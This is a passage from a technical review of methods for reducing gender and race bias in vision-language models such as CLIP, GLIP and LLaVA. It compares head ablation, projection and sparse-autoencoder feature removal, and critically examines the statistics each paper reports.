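An engineer may first want to know whether to edit the part of a model that processes images or the part that processes text. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, examined this in GLIP, a VLM that finds objects in a photograph from a list of names. GLIP has an image encoder, a text encoder and a fusion module that combines their features. It wrongly reported pets and furniture more often in photographs of women, and vehicles more often in photographs of men. The researchers measured bias by adding up these differences over all objects:

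$$\text{bias} = \sum_{\text{objects}} \left|\text{FPR}_{\text{men}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{women}}\right|$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of photographs without an object in which GLIP detects it. On MSCOCO, the total for 66 objects was 1.434, or about 2 percentage points per object. Some of this is noise, since comparing two random halves of the photographs of men gave 0.278.

Weng and colleagues then removed gender information from each input. Masking the people in the photographs reduced bias by 32.6%, and replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15.5%. On a second dataset, PASCAL-SENTENCE, the reductions were 13.0% and 5.6%. They also used causal mediation to find how much of the masking effect passed through each module's attention heads. On MSCOCO, the image encoder accounted for about 53% of the effect and the fusion module for about 56%. These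 shares overlap because the fusion module processes the image encoder's output.

About two-thirds of the measured bias remained when the person was completely hidden from GLIP. The rest of the scene is a likely source, for instance if the photographs of men show more streets and those of women more living rooms. No edit to how GLIP represents a person's gender would remove bias from that source.

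The researchers reduced the bias without switching off any heads. They used a face detector and a gender classifier to replace each face with a stock face of the other gender, then averaged the image features with and without the replacement. This reduced bias by 22.0% on MSCOCO and 9.0% on PASCAL-SENTENCE, while average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell only from 46.6 to 46.2 on MSCOCO. A similar averaging of gender words in the text encoder reduced bias by 7.8% and 1.2%, so the analysis had correctly predicted which encoder was the better target. However, the image repair closely resembled the test that led to it, since both hid a person's gender from the image encoder.

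### Measured effects and edits in LLaVA

A harder test uses one method to find the important layers and an unrelated one to edit them. Zhao and colleagues did this with the layer effects that they had measured in LLaVA-1.5-7B by swapping activations. For the edit, they scaled down some of the weights in a layer's MLP block. Their bias score is the average probability that LLaVA answers "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so lower is better, and it was 0.326 before any edit. With the weights at 70% of their original size, they reported:

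| Layer | Measured effect | Bias reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 0 | −0.038 | 0.043 |
| Language, 16 | −0.069 | 0.003 |
| Language, 31 | −0.076 | 0.182 |
| Vision, 0 | −0.039 | 0.183 |
| Vision, 15 | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Vision, 23 | −0.040 | 0.161 |

The effects are negative because the swap makes "yes" less likely, so −0.076 is the strongest effect in the table. The paper defines the change in bias as the score after the edit minus the score before, which would make reductions negative, yet it labels positive values as reductions. The label is probably right and the formula reversed, because Zhao and colleagues say that damage to the vision encoder makes LLaVA answer "no" by default, which would lower the score.

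The values in the table give a correlation of 0.18 when the effects keep their minus signs and −0.18 when only their size counts, not the published 0.33. The negative correlation means that larger effects went with slightly smaller reductions, but leaving out layer 16 changes it to +0.38. With only six layers, even a correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.66 to 0.90.

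The results also show signs of a measurement problem. LLaVA-1.5 takes its image features from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's encoder, so editing the last layer, vision layer 23, cannot affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed that this edit gave the same result at every strength and suggested that it might not be reaching the layer. But an edit with no effect should give a reduction of 0, and this one gave 0.161. If all the reductions are too high by that amount, editing vision layer 15 had almost no effect, and editing layer 16 had the largest effect of any edit and made the bias worse.

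LLaVA's image encoder never receives the question, so its activations are the same whichever gender the question names. Swapping them between the two versions of the question should therefore have no effect, but the paper reports an effect of about −0.04 for the vision layers.

Even if the reductions are real, they may reflect a loss of visual ability. A model that can't process the photograph and always answers "no" would get a perfect bias score of 0. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test whether the edited model could still recognise occupations. The simplest check would be to ask about the correct gender as well, since a model that still recognises the nurse should answer "yes". The experiment supports their advice to validate a target before editing it, but it provides little evidence about how well measured effects predict good edits in general.

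### Where a model stores a fact and where to change it

Better evidence on that question comes from a text-only language model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They used causal tracing to locate each fact. For example, GPT-J might complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces that probability almost to 0. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns.

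They edited the facts with ROME, a method that writes a new, false answer into the weights of a single layer. If tracing identifies the best place to edit, ROME should work best where restoring the activations brings back the most probability. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between editing success and restored probability was slightly negative (−0.13), and it was close to 0 in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

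ROME nearly always succeeded, which is one reason for caution. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results with other models, editing methods and measures of success. They also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to make GPT-J give the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

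Overwriting a fact only requires inserting a new answer somewhere that lets it outweigh the old one, which may be possible in many layers, whereas removing a bias requires intervening where the cue behind it passes through the model. The link between attribution and edit is even closer for CLIP's heads, because a head's contribution to the margin between "doctor" and "nurse" determines how ablating it will change that margin. That contribution doesn't determine the effect on a disparity, which depends on how many people in each group get a different label after the ablation. ViT-L/14 has only 64 heads in its last four layers, so an engineer can ablate each one in turn and measure the disparities directly on held-out photographs.

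## Removing gender and race features from internal representations

Ablating an attention head removes everything the head contributes, including information unrelated to gender. A finer edit removes only the part of an embedding, or of a layer's activations, that carries the sensitive attribute. Researchers have tried removing directions, single coordinates and the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

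### Projection and what it costs

Suppose that gender corresponds to a direction $u$ of length 1 in the model's internal space. The dot product $v \cdot u$ measures how far an embedding $v$ extends along that direction, and projection subtracts exactly that part:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

Afterwards $v' \cdot u = 0$ for every image, so nothing along $u$ distinguishes men from women.

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, and the first encodes gender (positive for men), so the gender direction is $u = (1, 0)$. The "doctor" prompt points along $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, which leans toward men. An image's "doctor" score is its dot product with $d$, ignoring CLIP's rescaling.

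| | Embedding | "Doctor" score | After projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.12 | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| Female doctor | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 |

The gap disappears, but if the model needs a score of at least 0.7 to answer "doctor", it used to recognise the man and now recognises neither. The loss occurs because the two directions are not perpendicular. Projection shortens the doctor direction to (0, 0.8), and evidence along it now counts for only

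$$1 - (u \cdot d)^2 = 1 - 0.36 = 0.64$$

of what it did before. With perpendicular directions nothing would be lost, while with $u \cdot d = 0.9$ only 19% would remain.

An attribute may also be encoded along several directions. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, then $v' = v - UU^\top v$ removes the components of $v$ along all of them at once.

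### Race and appearance directions in LLaVA

An early use of projection in a generative VLM comes from Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*. They wanted LLaVA-1.5 to stop commenting on people's perceived race and physical appearance when nobody had asked. They collected activations for 1,000 images with a prompt that elicited such comments, and for ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data that didn't mention these attributes. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

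$$u = \text{mean}(h_{\text{biased}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{ordinary}})$$

They scaled $u$ to length 1 and projected it out of the activations at every layer while the model generated its answer. Of 32 candidate directions, they chose the one that worked best on five image-prompt pairs.

The direction came from synthetic images but also worked on real photographs from MSCOCO, where mentions of race fell by 57% to 65%, depending on how the researchers counted them. GPT-4o judged that 64.5% of the descriptions matched their image before the edit and 64.3% after it. That check mainly caught invented details, so a description that only left out details would have passed.

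The direction contained more than race. Across 300 answers, the probabilities of "Black" and "Asian" fell most, followed by "coat", "professional" and "hair", which each fell by more than half as much as "Black". This may be because the two sets of examples also had different prompts and images, and the difference between their averages includes those differences. The experiment also counted only mentions, so it would not detect whether a model that no longer writes "Black" could still describe Black people less favourably.

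### Why editing single coordinates fails

If gender were confined to a few coordinates of an embedding, an engineer could remove it by overwriting them. A 2024 method called SFID takes this approach. It trains a classifier to predict the attribute, finds the coordinates the classifier relies on most, and replaces each with its average over images on which the classifier had low confidence.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested the assumptions behind SFID on CLIP embeddings of faces, which have 512 coordinates. Of the 100 coordinates most important for gender, 37 were also in the top 100 for race and 31 in the top 100 for age. Chance alone would give about 20, which is also the overlap between age and race, so the evidence for entanglement comes only from gender's overlaps with race and age. The important coordinates also changed with the dataset,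 with only 40 of the top 100 for gender the same in FairFace and FACET.

The most damaging result was that a new linear classifier trained on the edited embeddings still identified gender 94.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% before SFID.

This can happen because nothing in CLIP's training pushes the gender direction to line up with individual coordinates, which are just the axes in which the model stores its numbers. If the direction is spread evenly over all 512 coordinates, each holds 1/512 of its squared length, so overwriting 100 of them leaves 412/512, or about 80%, of that squared length.

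Zhao and colleagues therefore remove directions instead. Their method, SPD, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction it uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. It then adds the same neutral average back to every embedding along the removed directions, which doesn't restore any difference between people. The table shows how well a new classifier could predict each attribute afterwards:

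| Edit | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID, 100 gender coordinates | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| SPD, 5 gender directions | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| SPD, 10 gender directions | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| SPD, 10 race directions | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| SPD, 10 age directions | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Removing gender hardly affected race or age, but removing race or age did affect gender. Removing ten age directions even hid gender better than removing ten gender directions did.

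However, hiding an attribute better did not make the decisions much fairer. When CLIP ViT-B/32 classified occupations in FACET, the average gap between groups was 11.60 without an edit, 10.15 with SFID and 9.94 with five directions removed. The last two differ by much less than their standard deviations of about 0.8. Accuracy was 52.2%, 52.1% and 51.3%, respectively. It is also unclear what the gap measures. The printed formula averages the differences between groups in how often the model predicts each of 52 occupations, which can't exceed 3.8 percentage points. The published scores are higher than that, so they may instead be gaps in accuracy within each occupation.

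Both edits more than halved a measure of skew in the top 100 retrieval results, from 0.172 to 0.074 with SFID and 0.070 with SPD. SFID did so while leaving gender almost fully readable, so how well a classifier can read gender from an embedding is a poor guide to how much the model's results depend on gender.

### Switching off a feature instead of a direction

A sparse autoencoder can also be used to choose what to remove. If a feature has direction $w_j$ and activation $a_j$, setting the activation to 0 subtracts $a_j w_j$ from the reconstructed embedding and leaves the other features unchanged.

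In the two-dimensional example, suppose an SAE has learned a "doctor" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), a "male" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "female" feature with direction (−1, 0). The two images are then

$$(0.8, 0.8) = 1 \cdot \text{doctor} + 0.2 \cdot \text{male}, \qquad (-0.4, 0.8) = 1 \cdot \text{doctor} + 1 \cdot \text{female}$$

Switching off both gender features leaves (0.6, 0.8) for each image. Both images now score 1, which is better than the 0.64 after projection. But the result still leans toward men because the doctor feature does. The prompt "doctor" also leans toward men, and switching off the gender features doesn't change it because neither is active in it. A search for doctors among unedited images would therefore still favour men.

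An, Jang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in DeBiasLens, which they present in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. They train an SAE on the last layer of a model's image or text encoder, using face photographs or captions without labels for gender, age or race. They need these labels in the next step, to find what they call social neurons. For a group such as women, they list the features that are active in at least 90% of that group's examples, remove any that are also active in 90% of another group's, and pick the remaining feature with the highest average activation.

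DeBiasLens sets these features to 0 and rebuilds the embedding as $\hat v$. Because an SAE never rebuilds an embedding perfectly, the method mixes the result with the original:

$$v' = \alpha \hat v + (1-\alpha) v$$

The usual setting is $\alpha = 0.6$. Even with a perfect SAE, 40% of the unwanted feature would therefore remain.

### DeBiasLens and random features in CLIP

The main test used CLIP to retrieve 1,000 faces for prompts about personality, occupations, activities and stereotypes. The researchers measured Max Skew, which is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share of the results and its share in an even split. For two genders, a score of 0 means an even split, and a score of 33.5 means that about 70% of the faces are of the same gender.

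| Gender skew | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, unedited | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B/16, image encoder edited | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| ViT-B/16, text encoder edited | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| ViT-L/14, unedited | 31.5 | 23.2 | 30.0 |
| ViT-L/14, image encoder edited | 20.4 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| ViT-L/14, text encoder edited | 27.6 | 26.9 | 21.2 |

Editing the text encoder worked better than editing the image encoder in the smaller model, but worse in the larger one. For most prompts, editing both gave results between the two.

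A control experiment by An and colleagues casts doubt on the explanation. Switching off random features in the smaller model's image encoder gave a gender skew of 14.1, compared with 13.9 for switching off the gender features. The unedited model scored about 19 in a similar test. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from passing the embedding through the SAE rather than from removing gender features. The SAE discards information, which makes retrieval more random, and random retrieval looks fair on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. Using the rebuilt embedding alone ($\alpha = 1$) reduced gender skew further, to 10.6, but accuracy on ten easy image classes fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. At $\alpha = 0.6$, accuracy was still 97.5%.

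Switching off the age or race features left less of the corresponding skew than switching off random features. At full strength, age skew was 72.7 with the age features off and 90.1 with random features off, and race skew was 43.5 with the race features off and 57.6 with random features off. Switching off the age features at full strength also raised race skew to 63.0, but this did not happen at the usual setting.

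The edited embeddings still contained information about gender. A classifier identified gender correctly 95.9% of the time from the original image embeddings, 95.2% after the usual edit, and 92.7% from the rebuilt embedding alone. An and colleagues argue that no single direction can consistently separate the groups in the rebuilt embeddings because different images activate different features, but the classifier's accuracy shows that the groups are still easy to tell apart.

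### More "unknown" answers from InternVL2

DeBiasLens also works on the image encoders of generative models. One test of InternVL2-8B used yes-or-no questions about people in photographs, such as whether they could work under pressure, and measured how many questions had significantly different rates of "yes" for men and women. Switching off the gender features reduced this number by 40% to 50%, but also lowered a reasoning score on a general benchmark from 537 to 478. Pushing all the gender features below 0 instead cut the perception score on the same benchmark from 1,647 to 524.

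Another test, SB-Bench, uses questions that cannot be answered from the picture, so the right answer is typically "cannot be determined". Accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% on questions about gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% on questions about age. In the examples An and colleagues show, the edited model changes its answer from "yes" or "no" to "unknown".

The edit improved results on questions the picture doesn't answer, but so would a general tendency to answer "unknown" more often. That may be what happened, because switching off gender features helped more with age questions than with gender questions. Switching off age features instead gave almost the same results at $\alpha = 0.6$ and identical results, to two decimal places, at $\alpha = 1$. Adding questions that the picture does answer, such as whether a person is wearing glasses, would show whether "unknown" had become more common there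 too.

An and colleagues also note that the SAE can learn only what its training data cover, and that FairFace may underrepresent subtle or culturally specific biases. They add that the method assumes a few features can cleanly contain an attribute, which may not hold for groups defined by several attributes, such as older Black women. They also identify as an open question how the features interact with the parts of a model that connect images and text.

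### Weakening features according to the prompt

DeBiasLens switches off the same features whatever the user asks. SEM, the method of Guimard and colleagues, adjusts the features of CLIP's text embeddings to suit each prompt. Every feature gets a bias score $S_{\text{bias}}$, which is high if the feature responds specifically to one group, and a content score $S_{\text{content}}$, which is the share of neutral prompts on which it is less active than on the user's prompt. The two scores determine a multiplier:

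$$M_j = (1 + S_{\text{content}} - S_{\text{bias}})^2$$

The new activation is $M_j$ times the old one plus $(1 - M_j)$ times the feature's typical activation on neutral prompts. A feature with a content score of 0.2 and a bias score of 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.09, so it moves close to its neutral level. If both scores are 0.9, the multiplier is 1 and the feature does not change. SEM therefore preserves the subject of a prompt, along with any bias that shares a feature with the subject.

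SEM depends heavily on the content score. On Waterbirds, with the CLIP model ViT-B/16, the full method had a worst-group accuracy of 43.3%, compared with 8.1% without the score. Without it, SEM weakened every feature related to the background, which evidently removed much of the information that distinguishes the birds.

Guimard and colleagues also compared SEM with projection on prompts for 100 professions. After SEM, the embeddings of "a female doctor" and "a male doctor" had an average cosine similarity of 0.878 with the original embedding of "a doctor", compared with 0.415 after projection. This test favours SEM, though, because the researchers computed SEM's content scores from the same neutral prompt they used to measure how much content survived.

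Projection had inconsistent effects on skew in retrieval. On FairFace with stereotype prompts, it raised gender skew from 34.6 to 52.1 in ViT-B/16 but lowered it from 32.6 to 16.4 in ViT-L/14. SEM lowered it in both models, to 27.7 and 29.8 respectively. But on UTKFace, another face dataset, both methods slightly increased gender skew in ViT-L/14 and race skew in ViT-B/16.

### An SAE method without labels

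Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, combine SAE features with projection. Their method, DIAL, edits image embeddings. The engineer names the misleading attribute, such as "male" and "female", but doesn't have to label any images. CLIP itself sorts the images into those that match the attribute and those that don't. Each feature $j$ then gets an attribution score

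$$S_j = (\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}) \cos(f_j, t)$$

where $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are its average activations in the two sets, $f_j$ is its direction and $t$ is the text embedding of the attribute. A high score requires both that the feature is more active in, say, photographs of men and that its direction resembles the word "male".

DIAL projects out the subspace spanned by the highest-scoring features, but only for images that look likely to be misclassified. These are images that lie far from the centre of the class CLIP assigned them to, or whose assigned class differs from that of their nearest neighbours. A second version, DIAL+, doesn't need the name of the attribute. It switches off one feature at a time and looks for those whose removal most often changes the answer on these images.

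The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after each edit. The projection rows come from Guimard and colleagues, who derived the directions from text prompts and applied them to text embeddings. The two papers used different CLIP models, so readers can use the table to see how much each method improved on its baseline, but not to decide which method is best.

| Method and CLIP model | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after |
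|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 72.2% | 39.4% | 45.7% |
| SEM, ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 79.8% | 39.4% | 57.7% |
| Projection, ResNet-101 | 50.2% | 48.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |
| SEM, ResNet-101 | 50.2% | 75.0% | 49.9% | 58.8% |
| DIAL, ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 41.4% | 52.8% |
| DIAL, ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 85.2% | 31.9% | 68.7% |

DIAL+ did about as well as DIAL in three of the four cases, but reached only 42.3% on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32. In face retrieval, DIAL reduced gender skew from 30 to 11, age skew from 132 to 95 and ethnicity skew from 61 to 32.

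Yalavarthi and colleagues found projection more effective than setting the same features to zero. They suggest that zeroing leaves behind related features that the search missed, while projection removes the whole subspace but may harm legitimate features with similar directions. The two-dimensional example shows the same trade-off. Projection may work better in DIAL than in the comparison with SEM because DIAL applies it to images, selects the directions with an SAE, adjusts the strength and leaves most unsuspicious images unchanged.

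That selection could fail where a bias is very strong. ViT-L/14 classified 78% of the female doctors in FACET as nurses. If CLIP places most female doctors in the "nurse" class, they help to define its centre, and their neighbours are often in the same class. They would then look like typical nurses, and DIAL might not edit them. The method also still involves some tuning, since the researchers varied the range of settings it searched across datasets and models.

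### Fair and biased components in the same layer

All of these methods assume that an engineer knows where in the model to make the edit. Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, studied generative models such as LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They asked the models questions such as whether men or women generally make better computer scientists, with answer options such as "male", "female" and "both". Any image served only as a reference. The models often chose a fair answer while their probabilities still strongly favoured one group. Fairness peaked in the middle layers and fluctuated in the last ten.

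The two could also differ within a single layer. A transformer layer starts with the output $h_{i-1}$ of the previous one, adds the result of attention, and then adds the result of a feed-forward network:

$$\Delta_1 = h_{i-1}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \Delta_1 + \text{Attention}(\Delta_1), \qquad h_i = \Delta_2 + \text{FFN}(\Delta_2)$$

Lan and colleagues treat $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ as separate components and check which answer each one leads to. Sometimes one leads to a fair answer and the other to a biased one, so an edit to the whole layer would change both. (The formulas here omit a rescaling step.)

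Their method, RES-FAIR, averages the components that lead to fair answers and those that lead to biased ones. It then uses two projections:

$$v_{\text{debias}} = v - P_{\text{biased}}\,v, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \lambda_2 P_{\text{fair}}(\lambda_1 v_{\text{debias}})$$

$P_{\text{biased}}$ and $P_{\text{fair}}$ extract the parts of a vector that lie along the biased and fair directions, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength. Lan and colleagues report fairer answers and more reliable probabilities on two datasets without a loss of general reasoning ability.

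As printed, the formula's second projection keeps only what lies along the fair directions, which would discard most of the information about the question and the picture. It can also reintroduce bias. If the biased direction is (1, 0), the fair one is (0.6, 0.8), and both strengths are 1, the first step turns (0.8, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). The second turns that into (0.384, 0.512), which again has a component along the biased direction. The derivation guarantees an unbiased result only if the two directions are perpendicular.

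The task is also narrow, since a model that answers "both" when asked which gender makes better doctors may still mistake a female doctor in a photograph for a nurse.

### A caption for a visibly female doctor

BioPro, a captioning method by Lin and colleagues, is meant to remove gender only from images that leave it unclear. To find the gender directions, they took 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that were as alike as possible except in gender. They subtracted one image's internal representation from the other's in each pair and kept the two directions along which the differences were largest.

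The size of an image's component along the first direction indicates how clearly it shows gender. BioPro projects out both directions if this component is below a threshold $\delta$ and leaves the image alone otherwise. The threshold maximises

$$\int_0^{\delta} p_{\text{unclear}}(x)\,dx + \lambda \int_{\delta}^{\infty} p_{\text{clear}}(x)\,dx$$

where the two $p$ functions describe how the component is distributed in images with unclear and clear gender. The first term is the share of unclear images that BioPro edits, and the second is the share of clear images that it spares. In the main experiments on LLaVA-1.5, $\lambda$ was 3, so sparing clear images counted for more.

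These are the shares of captions that contained a gendered word:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, gender unclear | LLaVA-1.5, gender clear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.2% | 80.3% | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% | 12.3% | 64.1% |
| BioPro on every image | 20.3% | 61.9% | 11.3% | 55.5% |
| Best prompt | 21.8% | 61.8% | 8.3% | 48.9% |

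The threshold protects many of the clear images, and BioPro balances the two aims better than the prompts do. With LLaVA-1.5, however, a net of roughly 620 of the test set's 5,400 or so clear images still lost their gendered word, compared with roughly 225 of about 1,700 unclear ones. The measure doesn't check whether "man" or "woman" was correct, so some of the lost words may have been wrong.

Suppose LLaVA captions an image of a visibly female doctor as "a woman in scrubs, a nurse, talking to a patient". The caption should keep "woman" and change "nurse" to "doctor". If her gender component is above the threshold, BioPro does nothing, and both words stay. In the two-dimensional example, her component has a size of 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.3 her "doctor" score would remain at 0.40 while the man's remained at 1.12. If a surgical mask and cap brought her component below the threshold,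 BioPro would remove it. The caption might then correctly include "doctor", but it would probably use "person" instead of "woman".

BioPro therefore does not correct stereotyped occupations in the images where gender is most obvious. Lin and colleagues designed it for gendered words, and their captioning tests do not check occupations. Changing the threshold can't solve the problem, because one decision applies to the whole image. To get both the occupation and the gendered word right, an edit would have to act on one word at a time, removing gender while the model chooses between "doctor" and "nurse" but keeping it while the model chooses between "woman" and "person".

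## Why correcting one disparity can enlarge another

Several of the edits described so far helped one group but harmed another. Switching off CLIP's gender heads helped it recognise female doctors but made it worse at recognising nurses, and the fairness prompt in *FAIR_XAI* nearly closed one model's racial gaps while its gender gaps grew. The clearest explanations of this trade-off come from studies of image classifiers without a language component, because researchers can control exactly which cues the training pictures contain.

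### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

Until 2023, most tests of shortcut removal used datasets with a single known shortcut, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. Each picture shows a car against a background with an object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, for example an alley behind a sedan. The object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches in 95%. Neither matches in only 0.25% of the pictures.

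Li and colleagues tested methods that need labels for the shortcut. One of them, subsampling, discards training pictures until every combination of car type and labelled cue is equally common. Another, GroupDRO, keeps all the pictures but gives more weight to the combinations on which the model does worst. The researchers supplied labels for the background, the object or both. These accuracies follow from the gaps they report:

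| Training | Usual mix of pictures | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Subsampling, background labels | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Subsampling, both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
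| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| GroupDRO, both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Subsampling with background labels raised accuracy from 82% to 94% on images where only the background was misleading, but lowered it from 86% to 56% on images where only the object was misleading. Subsampling with object labels had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues conclude that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others.

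Labels for both cues largely prevented the problem, but subsampling and GroupDRO lost accuracy on the usual mix. Subsampling did badly there, probably because balancing the data on both cues leaves only 1% of the training pictures. GroupDRO with both labels narrowed the background gap from 15.3 to 10.9 points, but only because accuracy on the usual mix fell by more than accuracy where only the background was misleading, which also fell slightly. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did better, with accuracy of at least 90.8% in all four columns. It trains separate output layers on pictures with altered backgrounds and pictures with altered objects, then combines their predictions.

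Without labels, which gap shrinks and which grows can depend on when someone looks for the shortcut. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains again with more weight on the pictures the first model got wrong. After one pass through the data, the first model's answers matched the background in 83% of validation pictures and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Using the first model from one pass reduced the background gap from 15.3 points to 8.1 but increased the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. Using the one from two passes reduced the object gap to 5.3 but increased the background gap to 23.3. An attribution computed at one moment in training could mislead an engineer in the same way.

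Li and colleagues also looked for this effect in ordinary photographs from ImageNet, where the evidence is weaker. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, so classifiers learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Training on pictures with altered textures increased the effect of a watermark on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures. CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, had also learned the shortcut, and adding a watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points.

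### Losing a shortcut that happened to help

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proved when removing a shortcut harms a group in a simple linear classifier. Every feature has a strength. A feature that points to the correct class adds its strength to a margin, and a feature that points to the wrong class subtracts it:

$$\text{margin} = s_{\text{task}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

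The classifier is right exactly when the margin is above 0, meaning that the task feature and the helpful shortcuts together outweigh the misleading ones. Removing a shortcut deletes its term from the margin, whether it was helping or misleading.

The strengths come from the training data. If a feature points to the correct class in a share $\rho$ of the training examples, its strength is

$$s = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

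This is 0 for a feature that is right half the time, 1.5 for one that is right 82% of the time and 2.9 for one that is right 95% of the time. (If the training data contain no exceptions, the formula would give infinity, and the strength depends instead on how large the feature's values are.)

Suppose a model tells doctors from nurses by their equipment, with a strength of 1, and by two shortcuts. Shortcut A is hair length, with a strength of 1.5, and shortcut B is the colour of the scrubs, with a strength of 1.2. These are the margins for four groups of doctors:

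| Group | Original | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misleads | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only A misleads | 0.7 | 2.2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Only B misleads | 1.3 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both mislead | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1 |

A doctor with short hair and pink scrubs belongs to the third group. The original model classifies this doctor correctly because the hair cue offsets the scrubs cue, giving a margin of 1 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3. Without the hair cue, the margin falls to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the model predicts "nurse". According to the theorem, removing a helpful shortcut causes such an error exactly when the group's margin was above 0 but no larger than the shortcut's strength.

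Removing a shortcut always raises the lowest margin, here from −1.7 to −0.2, so worst-group accuracy can never fall in this model, though it may not rise. After A is removed, the model still mislabels the doctors for whom both cues are misleading, and it labels only two of the four groups correctly, down from three. If B had a strength of 0.8, removing A alone would have been enough to get all four groups right, because the equipment would outweigh B.

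In this example, the model relies on the colour of the scrubs equally before and after the edit, with a strength of 1.2. The edit only removes a cue that had compensated for the colour when doctors wore pink scrubs. The arithmetic is similar when two feature gaps nearly cancel and removing one exposes the other. A wider gap on UrbanCars therefore doesn't prove Li and colleagues' conclusion that a model has come to rely more on the remaining shortcut.

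The UrbanCars results also fit the theorem's prediction that once the background has no influence, accuracy should not depend on whether the background is misleading. After subsampling with background labels, accuracy was nearly the same on images where only the object was misleading (56.2%) and on images where both cues were (56.8%). After GroupDRO with the same labels, accuracy was 69.1% and 39.5% respectively, so that model evidently still used the background.

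### Watermarks on waterbirds

Alavi tested the theorem on a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a semi-transparent watermark. In the training pictures, the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time and the watermark matched 90% of the time. To remove a shortcut, Alavi retrained the classifier, a ResNet-50, on composite pictures in which only that cue varied at random. The table shows averages over five training runs:

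| Shortcut removed | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not reported | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not reported | 85.8% |
| Both | not reported | not reported | 98.2% |

Removing the background cue raised the error rate from 2.7% to 6.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. It also cut the worst group's error rate from 33.5% to 6.6%, so most engineers would accept the trade. But someone who tested only the first group would have concluded that the edit did harm.

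These were image classifiers, but Alavi repeated the test with CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, once retraining the encoder and once training only a classifier on top of it. In both cases, the average changes had the predicted signs. The test didn't cover classification with text prompts.

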